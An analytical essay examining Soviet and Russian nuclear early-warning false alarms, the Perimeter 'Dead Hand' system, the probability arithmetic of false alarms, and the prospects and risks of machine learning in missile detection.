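The procedure came out of a dispute in the late 1960s between missile designers with different ideas of how a nuclear war would go. A government commission considered launch on warning but recommended a plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars close enough to the United States to give its leaders much warning. Retaliation also required relatively few surviving weapons. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

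In the early 1980s, Soviet planners began preparing to launch missiles while an attack was still in progress. They hardened silos so that a missile could take off even after a warhead hit the next silo. But Podvig says the leaders would still have waited for the first explosions. If he is right, the Soviet Union already had much of the protection that Blair wanted for the United States. Sunlight on clouds could have led to a preliminary command, but a launch would normally have required explosions too.

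### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Popular accounts usually give Petrov most of the credit. Physics Today says that his thinking "averted nuclear war", while NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that it may have done so. Chatham House writes that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Blair thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if officers had told them that an attack was under way and they had only a couple of minutes to decide.

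If Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing, several other things would still have had to go wrong for a war to start. The officers at three higher command centers would have had to believe the alarm, even as the radars continued to show nothing. The leaders would have had to agree to act, and then to depart from the usual procedure by launching before any warheads had landed. Podvig thinks somebody would probably have recognized the alarm as false, and that the worst likely outcome was a preliminary command.

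Earlier incidents support him. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the warning reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the system treated the track of an American missile used for calibration as an attack. Neither mistake led the leadership to start the launch procedure.

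Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported the 1983 alarm as a real attack, but an incident in the mid-1970s gives some reason to doubt this. A technical fault automatically sent about 30 missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and officers at the others recognized the order as a mistake. This suggests that Petrov was not unusual in distrusting the equipment, although an order to go on alert may be easier to disbelieve than a report of incoming missiles.

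The main weakness in Podvig's case is the shortage of records. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but a secretive military might have considered it without leaving evidence that researchers can see. He also accepts that the procedure technically allowed a launch based on warning alone, and he wrote in 2002 that the 1972 plan to combine satellites and radars was meant to make such a launch possible. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which he co-wrote, called the incident "all but disastrous" in 2000.

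Other specialists describe Soviet plans differently. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists launch on warning among the three kinds of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly committed to retaliating only after an attack. This is consistent with Podvig's statement that the Soviet government never tried to explain its procedures to the Americans, but it means that his account depends on memoirs, interviews and a few documents.

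Even so, his account is more convincing than the popular one because it describes the steps between an alarm and a launch, which the popular one mostly skips. Chatham House also believes the Soviet plan was to launch under attack, not on warning, which makes its claim that retaliation could easily have followed hard to defend. Petrov made a good decision with poor information and probably ended the alarm sooner. That is a smaller achievement than preventing a nuclear war, though a preliminary command would itself have been dangerous. It would have removed the physical barrier to a launch and given a reserve command post authority to retaliate under set conditions, an arrangement connected with Perimeter.

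### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

A later false alarm may have reached the Russian president. On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was larger than any previously launched from the site, and a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it.

Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket looked like a Trident, an American submarine missile. Its third stage had burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view and trailed behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then reached a speed and height similar to a Trident's second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at about the time a Trident would. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path missiles from the main American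 fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the Russian radars before a larger attack.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders confer and send the preliminary command. Forden and colleagues accept that he took part in assessing the alarm. Podvig doubts it, because no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. There is also some evidence that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The Russian news agency Interfax had already reported that missile defenses had shot down the rocket, but Russia had none in the region.

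So it is doubtful that the warning reached Yeltsin in time for him to make a decision. Even if it did, no account suggests that he or anyone else sent the preliminary command.

This time a radar raised the alarm and satellites could provide evidence against it, the reverse of 1983. Several Oko satellites were watching the American missile fields and would have detected a large launch well before the radars could. But they could not detect missiles from submarines, so they could not show that the rocket was harmless. The Russians reportedly tracked it for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, and then ended the alert. Petrov's argument about five missiles would have helped little here, because the Russians had reason to fear a single one.

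By 1999, satellite failures had left Oko unable to watch the missile fields for almost five hours a day. Forden and colleagues warned that the danger of accidental war might be greater than ever. Podvig, writing alone two years later, thought the loss of warning was very unlikely to increase the risk of an accident, because the military had never relied heavily on the system.

On paper, Russia now gives warning a larger role. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024, the government added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons to the conditions. Podvig suspects that Russia wants to keep attackers uncertain and that the basic procedure has not changed. If he is wrong, a false alarm could now lead Russia to launch without waiting for an explosion to confirm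 an attack.

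## How automatic the Perimeter system was

Podvig thinks the Soviet Union planned to wait for the first explosions before retaliating. Such a plan works only if a launch order can still reach the missiles after an attack has begun, and Soviet engineers built Perimeter for this purpose. Its central part is a set of command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below, so an order can arrive even if the attack has destroyed the telephone lines and ground transmitters.

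There is good evidence that the command rockets exist, but what can launch them is much less certain. Some former Soviet officials said that sensors could launch them without anyone pressing a button. A colonel who worked on the system said that officers in a bunker made the final decision. One engineer said that he had designed an automatic trigger and that the General Staff had rejected it.

### The reported sequence

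The fullest public accounts date from 2009, when David Hoffman published his book *The Dead Hand* and Nicholas Thompson wrote about Perimeter in Wired magazine. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, summarizes Hoffman's description, and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarizes Thompson's. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, had described the system 16 years earlier. Combined, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

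1. In a crisis, the leaders or the General Staff switch the system on. **A person acts here.**
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring light, ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an attack, the equipment tests whether it can still reach the political and military leaders.
4. If it cannot, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a hardened bunker, in some versions after a set delay.
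5. The officers decide whether to launch the command rockets. **A person acts here, in some accounts.**
6. The rockets broadcast launch orders, and the surviving missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

The main dispute is over step 5. If the officers have a real choice, Perimeter belongs to the third of the four degrees of automation, in which a machine transfers launch authority but doesn't launch anything. If they have no choice, or if there are no officers, it belongs to the fourth once somebody has switched it on. Even then it would differ from Kahn's doomsday machine, which nobody could control. KPBS (2009) nevertheless introduced an interview with Thompson by calling Perimeter "a doomsday machine of sorts".

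Blair gives the most technical detail. The General Staff switches the system on by sending a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles. If the station then loses contact and detects nuclear explosions nearby, its equipment assembles a complete launch order. A buried low-frequency antenna transmits the order to command rockets in silos and on trucks as far as 600 miles away. These rockets launch automatically and fly for about 30 minutes on paths that cross all the missile fields.

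Perimeter's last step sends the launch order directly to the missiles, bypassing many officers who might otherwise have refused it. According to Beudot, many Soviet officers who received a launch order during earlier exercises tried to telephone headquarters to check that it was genuine. Beudot puts three duty officers in the Perimeter bunker, so in this account only three people, instead of hundreds, could still question the order.

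### Two triggers for the same rockets

Much of the confusion about Perimeter comes from the name "Dead Hand". In the early 1990s John Hines, an American defense analyst, interviewed retired Soviet officers and officials, and he published the records as part of a doctoral thesis. One interviewee was Vitalii Kataev, a former senior adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the defense industry. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) records Kataev saying in June 1993 that there were two ways to launch the command rockets.

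In the first, people at the central command post launch the command rockets because enemy warheads are about to land and the normal procedure would take too long. In the second, the decision maker at the center only removes a block. Each rocket's own automatic trigger then launches it if nearby sensors detect a nuclear strike. Kataev used "Dead Hand" only for this automatic trigger, so a witness could deny that the Soviet Union ever deployed the Dead Hand without denying that it had command rockets.

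This distinction helps explain a puzzling interview with General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's main secret manual on strategy. He first told Hines that the Soviet Union had built a system in which a missile signaled the remaining weapons to fire once ground tremors indicated a massive strike. A few minutes later he said that automatic retaliation could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that the idea "was rejected and it was not developed in practice." He later listed "the system of automatic missiles" among the working ways to send a launch order. He was probably describing rockets that transmitted automatically after a person had launched them, though his first answer fits this reading badly.

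Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the country's leading missile research institute, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, including its seismic, light and radiation sensors. His director and a senior party official approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, so the trigger "was never realized."

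Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told Hines that such a system was in place. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would launch several command rockets, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button." If Surikov was right, Korobushin had advised Akhromeev to reject the same trigger he described to Hines as operational.

Korobushin may have meant that nobody at the missile silos had to push a button, which is true in every version. But he also said the system would work after an attack had destroyed every nuclear command center, which is hard to reconcile with a system that relied on officers in a bunker. He had a reason to make retaliation sound as certain as possible. He was answering a question about an American directive that, according to press reports, called for early strikes on Soviet leaders, and he replied that such strikes "would have been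 futile".

### How the witnesses could know

| Witness | Position | What launches the command rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who helped build Perimeter | Duty officers, after sensors detect an attack and contact with the leaders fails |
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, responsible for their control systems | Sensors, once somebody has activated the system |
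| Kataev | Party adviser on strategic arms | Either people at the center or sensors |
| Danilevich | General Staff strategist | Probably people; he said that automatic retaliation was rejected |
| Surikov | Missile engineer | Not sensors; he designed that trigger and said it was rejected |
| Blair | American analyst who interviewed designers and operators | Automatic equipment, with a small team for some mechanical steps |

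Yarynich probably knew the working system best. A 2012 West Hawaii Today account of his career describes how he proved that a radio signal could get out of a command post inside a mountain, and the next year was given the job of perfecting Perimeter, a troubled, "partially automatic" system. Decades later he was still proud of it. "The Perimeter system is very, very nice," he told Thompson, in a conversation that History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* reproduces. He liked that it relieved politicians and the military of "unique responsibility".

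He may have exaggerated the safeguards out of pride. Hoffman and Thompson both relied on him, so their matching accounts of the duty officers are not independent.

Korobushin and Kataev, who described a fully automatic trigger, were not independent sources either. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev took part. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a version of the research written for the Pentagon, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) explain that they tried to interview people separately so that they would not influence each other, but could not always do so. Hines taped the interview in which he and Danilevich discussed the trigger, but had only notes of those with Korobushin, Kataev and Surikov. Notes could easily omit a qualification such as "after the officers agree".

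Kataev was also at a disadvantage because he followed the party's decisions on weapons, and the General Staff did not tell the party everything. He insisted to Hines that the Soviet Union had never accepted limited nuclear strikes, but Danilevich described a planned strike with only eight missiles and said that the Central Committee had no real idea what the planners were doing. If a party official approved Surikov's trigger and the General Staff later rejected it, Kataev could have known about the approval but not the rejection. That would explain his mistake, if he made one, though he also said that the rockets were "definitely operational by the early 1980s", before the likely date of the rejection.

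Hines asked another general, Iurii Kirshin, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would know more about nuclear doctrine, and Kirshin chose Danilevich. He said Korobushin was very knowledgeable technically, but that rocket officers often did not know the reasons for their orders. Danilevich was therefore better placed to know whether the leadership had approved automatic retaliation, while Korobushin was better placed to know how the equipment worked.

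Surikov's testimony deserves particular weight because he had little to gain from it. If he had wanted to impress his American visitor, he would hardly have invented a story in which his superiors rejected his design.

Most likely, Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic trigger, the General Staff rejected it, and the deployed system left the last step to people. The evidence for the rejection comes from two witnesses who seem to have known different parts of the story. The evidence that duty officers had a real choice is weaker because it comes mostly from Yarynich.

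Blair supports Yarynich only in part. He wrote that a small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". He may have been describing the same team as Yarynich, while doubting that it would ever refuse. Blair had been a launch officer and a Pentagon official, according to The Independent's report on his claims, and American officials confirmed key details of what the Russians told him.

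### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair concluded from his interviews that the first missile had transmitted the launch order to the second.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a modified SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them from space. An SS-18, the largest Soviet nuclear missile, then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

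The tracking data confirm that two missiles flew that day, which is more independent evidence than exists for any other part of Perimeter, but they do not by themselves show that one flight caused the other. The 40-minute gap is longer than the 30 minutes that Blair gives for a command rocket's flight, so the SS-18 presumably launched some time after it received the order. The delay could have been built into the system or added as an extra precaution for the test.

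Even if Blair's account is entirely accurate, the test covered only the beginning and end of the sequence. He does not say that any sensor had to detect an explosion, or that the station had to lose contact with the General Staff. A rocket can relay an order the same way whether a computer or an officer launched it. The test is therefore strong evidence for the command rockets but almost none for an automatic trigger.

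The dates help a little with the dispute between Korobushin and Surikov. Hines notes that Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so he probably rejected the automatic trigger after that. Beudot puts Perimeter's entry into service in 1985, so the General Staff could have rejected the trigger and still put the tested rockets into service.

### How it could launch by mistake

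A false alarm might lead the leaders to switch Perimeter on. Switching it on would not launch anything by itself, which is why its builders thought it would let leaders wait. But it would remove one barrier to a mistaken launch, and the value of that barrier depends on how often the leaders think they are in a crisis.

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and that somebody would activate it only in a crisis. Kataev then said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, even "a pre-wartime period", and had kept somebody on duty every night. Leaders who shared this view could have left Perimeter on for years.

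Fear of a surprise attack would have given Soviet leaders a reason to keep Perimeter switched on. Beudot writes that they feared American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, which could supposedly destroy Moscow in six minutes. They might not have managed to switch the system on in that time, so leaving it normally off would have given poor protection against the attack they feared most. But Korobushin's answer about earthquakes is weak if the system was normally on.

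Whether the system could distinguish an earthquake from an attack depends on how the designers combined its sensors. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no radiation. An explosion in an ammunition store produces a tremor, a flash and a pressure wave, but no radiation. A reactor accident can release radiation without much of a tremor. A trigger that required all four signals would ignore all three events, but then, as in the always/never dilemma, one broken sensor could prevent a wanted launch.

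Korobushin spoke of a combination of signals, but Kataev listed light, seismic shock, radiation and air density, joined by "or". If Hines's notes record Kataev's words accurately and Kataev meant them literally, a single kind of signal might have been enough.

A nuclear explosion that was not an attack would be harder to rule out. Slate asked in 2007 whether an accident or a terrorist bomb in Russia could set off the system. Either would produce every signal on the list. The designers could have guarded against this by requiring explosions in many places at once, and Danilevich spoke of tremors from "a massive hit". None of the four Soviet witnesses Hines questioned about the trigger said how many explosions it would take.

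A real attack could also produce the wrong response. According to Danilevich, by the early 1980s the General Staff was preparing options to answer a few warheads with a few of its own. But Perimeter, as Blair describes it, would launch a "massive salvo". Sensors that measure light and tremors also cannot identify the attacker. Soviet leaders worried about China as well as the United States, and an automatic system with fixed targets might have retaliated against the wrong country.

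The communications test is supposed to prevent such mistakes, because living leaders could take over the decision. But links can fail for many reasons, including sabotage, a power failure, or a conventional attack on command posts. Danilevich was particularly worried about nuclear explosions at very high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse can knock out control equipment over a wide area.

The two conditions are also not independent. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whatever its cause, could set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure. The central weakness of this fail-deadly design is that the broken links would count as evidence that the leaders were dead and would also keep any surviving leaders from switching the system off.

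If officers have the final decision, they are the last protection against all these errors. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity". Beudot reports that Yarynich believed the officers might refuse to launch even during a real attack, because there would be no point if half the globe was already in ruins. But Hoffman feared that a well-drilled crew would "naturally push the button" once every item on its short checklist was complete.

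Some Soviet officers had disregarded a doubtful order before, in the false combat alert of the mid-1970s. According to Beudot, they either did nothing or telephoned headquarters to check. Officers in the Perimeter bunker could not check this way, because they would receive launch authority only if headquarters had stopped answering. Their evidence would be the sensor readings, the loss of contact, and anything they could feel or hear from inside the bunker.

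Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias in a crisis, and the officers' situation would encourage it. Yarynich's hope was not unreasonable, but nobody can rehearse the decision realistically, because officers in an exercise know that the world outside is intact.

### What American communications rockets did

Danilevich defended the Soviet system by telling Hines that the United States had built the same type first. He was referring to the US Air Force's ERCS, which put a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile so that Strategic Air Command could still send orders during a nuclear attack. Hines replied that somebody had to push a button to launch the American rocket. Danilevich agreed, and added that the rocket then transmitted its signal automatically.

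ERCS therefore resembled only the last step of Perimeter. It had no sensors to detect an attack, and losing contact with the president did not bring it closer to launch. People first had to decide to retaliate and load their order onto the rocket. They could still have made that decision because of a false warning, but ERCS would not have added a false detection of its own.

The Soviet command rockets may have been a response to the American ones. Korobushin told Hines that the United States had flying command centers, which he called "L-492", that used a recording of the president's voice to send launch orders. He said the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. The Air Force designated ERCS, the American rocket system, 494L, so Korobushin may have confused the rockets with the command aircraft. His date, if correct, suggests that Soviet engineers had a way to send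 orders by rocket years before the General Staff considered Surikov's trigger.

Blair saw the launch authority that presidents delegated to military commanders as the closer American equivalent. He wrote that these commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter reportedly checked for the same two conditions.

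The American arrangement relied on commanders to judge whether the conditions held. A commander could consider whether an explosion was an accident, ask other bases what they had observed, and choose a smaller response. But it also gave launch authority to people whom no president could supervise in an emergency, and any of them could misjudge the situation. Perimeter kept that authority with the center until somebody switched the system on. Blair thought both arrangements were dangerous and wanted both countries to dismantle them.

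### What is known about Perimeter today

In 1993, Blair wrote that Russia kept Perimeter on combat alert at all times and was spending heavily to modernize it. Korobushin had said ten months earlier that it was not on. Both could have been right if crews kept the equipment ready while the General Staff withheld the message that would activate it. Beudot describes Perimeter as constantly collecting and analyzing data, which is compatible with Korobushin's account only if the sensors work while the trigger is off.

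Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place but "on lower alert". He also said that American and Russian officials were reluctant to discuss it and that Yarynich thought speaking openly might put him in danger. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

In a later report, probably from November 2018, the Russian news agency Interfax-AVN claimed in its headline that Perimeter "has been modernized." The report, which Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates, quoted an interview with Viktor Yesin, who had led the main staff of the rocket forces from 1994 to 1996. Yesin, no longer in that post, was also warning that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon retaliation and plan to strike first.

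In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with President Trump. His remark is evidence that a senior Russian official found the name useful as a threat, but he did not describe the system or indicate whether anyone had switched it on. The vagueness suited his purpose, because people who hear the name tend to imagine a fully automatic system, whether or not Russia has one.

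The public evidence leaves open basic questions about the present system, including which signals it requires, how long it waits and how many officers are on duty. Outsiders also cannot verify what modernization has changed. New radios and rockets would make an intended launch more reliable without changing who decides, but new software could remove the officers' decision entirely. A foreign satellite could not detect that change by observing the command rockets or a test like the one in 1984.

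## The arithmetic of false alarms

A warning system that almost never makes a mistake can still be wrong most of the times it reports an attack, because real attacks are even rarer than its mistakes. Nobody knows the true values of the inputs for nuclear war, so the round numbers in the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Why a rare event makes a good detector untrustworthy

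Suppose a real nuclear attack comes on average once in 1,000 years, and the warning system always detects it. Suppose also that on average once in 100 years the system raises a false alarm that passes every test, so the officers on duty cannot distinguish it from a real one. In 1,000 years they would get, on average, one real alarm and ten false ones. The chance that any such alarm is real is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

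This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once somebody has observed its effect. If *a* is the yearly rate of real attacks and *f* is the yearly rate of false alarms that pass every test, then:

chance that the alarm is real = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm per century, which would be an excellent record for most machines, and detects a real attack once every 1,000 years on average. A leader who fired on every convincing alarm would start a war by mistake ten times out of eleven. For 90 percent of these alarms to be real, false ones would have to come only once in 9,000 years.

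In a crisis, an attack becomes more likely, so *a* rises. If *a* rises a hundredfold, an alarm from the same machine is real about 91 percent of the time.

| | Calm | Crisis | Crisis with looser tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks per year | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| False alarms per year that pass every test | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 91% | 9% |

A false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when a sensible leader has good reason to believe it. In calm times he has good reason to wait. One alarm in eleven during a crisis is false, and he cannot tell which. A month-long crisis has only about one chance in 1,200 of including a false alarm. The leader may also overestimate the danger. If an attack has become ten times more likely but he thinks it has become a hundred times more likely, he will put the chance that the alarm is real at 91 percent when it is 50 percent.

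The last column of the table shows what happens if officers also relax their tests. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of how NORAD did this. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two justified a high-confidence report. In a crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one mistaken sensor could be enough to justify such a report. Blair also wrote that NORAD was prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

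It is reasonable to believe an alarm more readily in a crisis, but anyone who also accepts weaker evidence needs to account for the extra false alarms. In the example, the looser tests exactly cancel the effect of the crisis. A leader who did not know how many false alarms those tests let through would still think the alarm was 91 percent reliable.

All of this depends on *a*, which nobody can measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such a probability as a degree of belief and warns that the evidence for it may be so limited that the figures are "fuzzy". A president can therefore use Bayes' rule to see how much of his conclusion comes from what he believed before the alarm, but not to determine what he should believe.

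### What a second sensor is worth

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is the usual way to make *f* small. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each raise one false alarm a year, at random times, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. The two alarms overlap if one starts up to ten minutes before or after the other, which is a window of 20 minutes. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the alarms would coincide about once in 26,000 years.

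Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the two systems' faults are independent. If 1 percent of the radar network's false alarms come from a fault that also makes the satellite system report an attack, perhaps in a computer that handles both, the joint error happens about once a century. That is roughly 260 times as often as it would if the faults were independent.

A third sensor would not help much. If all three were independent, their ten-minute alarms would coincide about once in 900 million years, but if they shared the fault, all three would still report a false attack once a century. After the second sensor, engineers probably gain more by looking for shared faults than by adding sensors.

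*NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) summarizes a 1987 study by Carter, who thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to be wrong at the same time, but cautioned that a warning system with a common failure mode "may defeat itself". The 1980 chip failure, which corrupted NORAD's messages downstream of the sensors, was a fault of this kind.

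### How much testing would be needed

Engineers could try to establish *f* by running a machine for a long time and counting its mistakes. If mistakes come at random at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which is 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A clean record of *n* years therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*.

The builders of a retaliation machine would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure to show that it would fire by mistake less than once in 10,000 years. They could get these by running 1,000 copies for 30 years. But copies of the same program that receive the same data will make the same mistake, so running 1,000 copies in one bunker would provide little more evidence than running one.

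Barrett and colleagues apply a version of this rule to the whole nuclear confrontation between the United States and Russia. They assume that the present warning systems and procedures date from about 1975, so by 2012 there had been 37 years without an inadvertent war. That record rules out a yearly risk above about 8 percent. By 2026, with 51 years, the limit falls to about 6 percent. The risk may be far lower, but the absence of war alone cannot prove it.

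The record provides even less evidence about the last steps before a launch, because few alarms have got that far. The American data that Barrett and colleagues use contain six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983, and none became a missile attack conference. With only six cases, the chance that the next one would escalate could still be as high as 39 percent.

Simulation can produce thousands of test years in a day, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to simulate. New software also restarts the count, because the years without a false alarm were recorded with the old version.

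### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed attacks

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the detector harder to trigger, but it then misses more rockets. Suppose software scores each flash of heat by how much it resembles a rocket. Harmless flashes score 0 on average and rockets score 5, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the alarm sounds at a score of 3 or higher, the software misses about 2 percent of rockets, and a million harmless flashes produce about 1,350 false alarms. If it sounds at 4 or higher, the false alarms fall to about 32, but the software misses about 16 percent of rockets.

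This would hardly matter in an attack with hundreds of missiles, since the software would still report most of them. It would matter if an enemy began with one or two missiles to blind the radars. Requiring two sensors to agree has a similar drawback. If each independently misses 5 percent of attacks, the rule misses almost 10 percent. Accepting a report from either sensor would miss only one attack in 400, but it would also accept the false alarms of both.

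Waiting for more data can reduce both kinds of error, but it leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* examines this choice for an intelligence analyst who can alert a leader now or wait to learn more. The analyst's decision depends partly on how fast she thinks the crisis is moving.

Where a state should set its threshold depends on what each error would cost. Let *F* be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *M* the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, launching does less expected harm than waiting only if:

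*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A state with submarines that an enemy cannot find loses little by waiting. If it judges *F* to be twenty times *M*, it should be at least 95 percent sure before it fires, so even the crisis alarm that is 91 percent reliable would not be enough. A state that could lose its whole arsenal, and so its ability to retaliate, might judge the two harms equal and fire at anything above 50 percent. The same alarm from identical sensors could therefore lead one state to wait and the other to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise argues that assessing the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command requires considering a country's nuclear posture.

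The formula makes a launch look more reasonable than it may be, because firing back does not stop the missiles already on their way. *M* is large only for a leader who values retaliation highly for its own sake, or who expects his missiles to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired.

China has traditionally had a small arsenal and has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its planners have reason to fear missing an attack. In 2018, Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on artificial intelligence and autonomy in military technology. According to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, she found that the Chinese writers were mainly concerned with missed attacks, unlike American military analysts. The formula would predict this, though technical papers are only indirect evidence of what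 China's leaders would do.

Richter and Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, add more recent signs. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China has radars and infrared satellites that would let it fire back before the first warhead explodes. Chinese military writers stress speed, and an official source praised a research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But Chinese researchers also study how to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites, and a writer in the armed forces' newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation.

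Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, but they say they cannot be highly confident. Much of their evidence is that Chinese journals rarely discuss such a rule, which is weak evidence because a military may keep its launch rules out of technical journals.

### What machine learning could improve

A detector that better distinguishes rockets from clouds can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms without lowering the threshold, and machine learning might provide one. Machine learning needs examples, and harmless ones are plentiful because satellites constantly observe sunlit clouds, fires and debris. Missile tests and space launches supply examples of real rockets. A program trained on enough of this data might have recognized the reflections that alarmed Petrov's crew.

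Some Chinese experts are optimistic for this reason. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgment. Other Chinese experts she cites worry about escalation and nuclear misuse.

The main obstacle is the lack of data from a real nuclear missile attack. A program can learn what one rocket looks like, but it has to learn what an attack looks like from simulations, which contain the designers' guesses about how an enemy would begin. Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles was a guess of the same kind. If such a guess is wrong, training a program on ten thousand simulations that share it will not correct it. An enemy who wants to surprise the system also has good reason to attack in a way the designers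 did not expect.

The shortage of real attacks also makes a program's confidence hard to interpret. Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it later reports a 99 percent chance of attack. That figure is right only if attacks are as common as harmless events, as they were in training. If only one in 10,000 of the events the program examines is a real attack, the correct figure is about 1 percent. Engineers can correct for this, but they have to assume a rate of real attacks, and nobody knows the true rate.

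An enemy could also exploit the program. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that carefully altered data can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and they knew of no complete solution. They also described how tampering with the training data can make a network learn the wrong patterns. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* accepts that AI is in principle well suited to analyzing sensor data and identifying threats quickly, but warns that current models can confidently produce false information.

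Machine learning can also undo the benefit of a second sensor. Richter and Tom describe Chinese research on "data fusion", in which a program combines measurements from several sensors into a single assessment of whether an object is a missile. This reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But the sensors then depend on the same program, and a fault in it could make them appear to agree. Officers with little time might accept the combined assessment without asking whether the satellites and the radars had each detected something. Designers could keep the sensors as independent checks by using a separate program to classify each one's data and showing officers each result.

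### Published estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly risk of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, meaning one in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that nuclear power plant engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one. The model adds the yearly rates of events when any one of them would be enough. When an event matters only if several conditions also hold, the model multiplies its rate by the probability of each condition.

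In calm periods, the modeled war starts when a false alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, officers escalate it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm can start the war if officers have not explained it before the leader must decide. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this adds little to the total risk.

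| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Between one and three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Missile display conferences per year | 43 to 255 | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | None or two | The same records |
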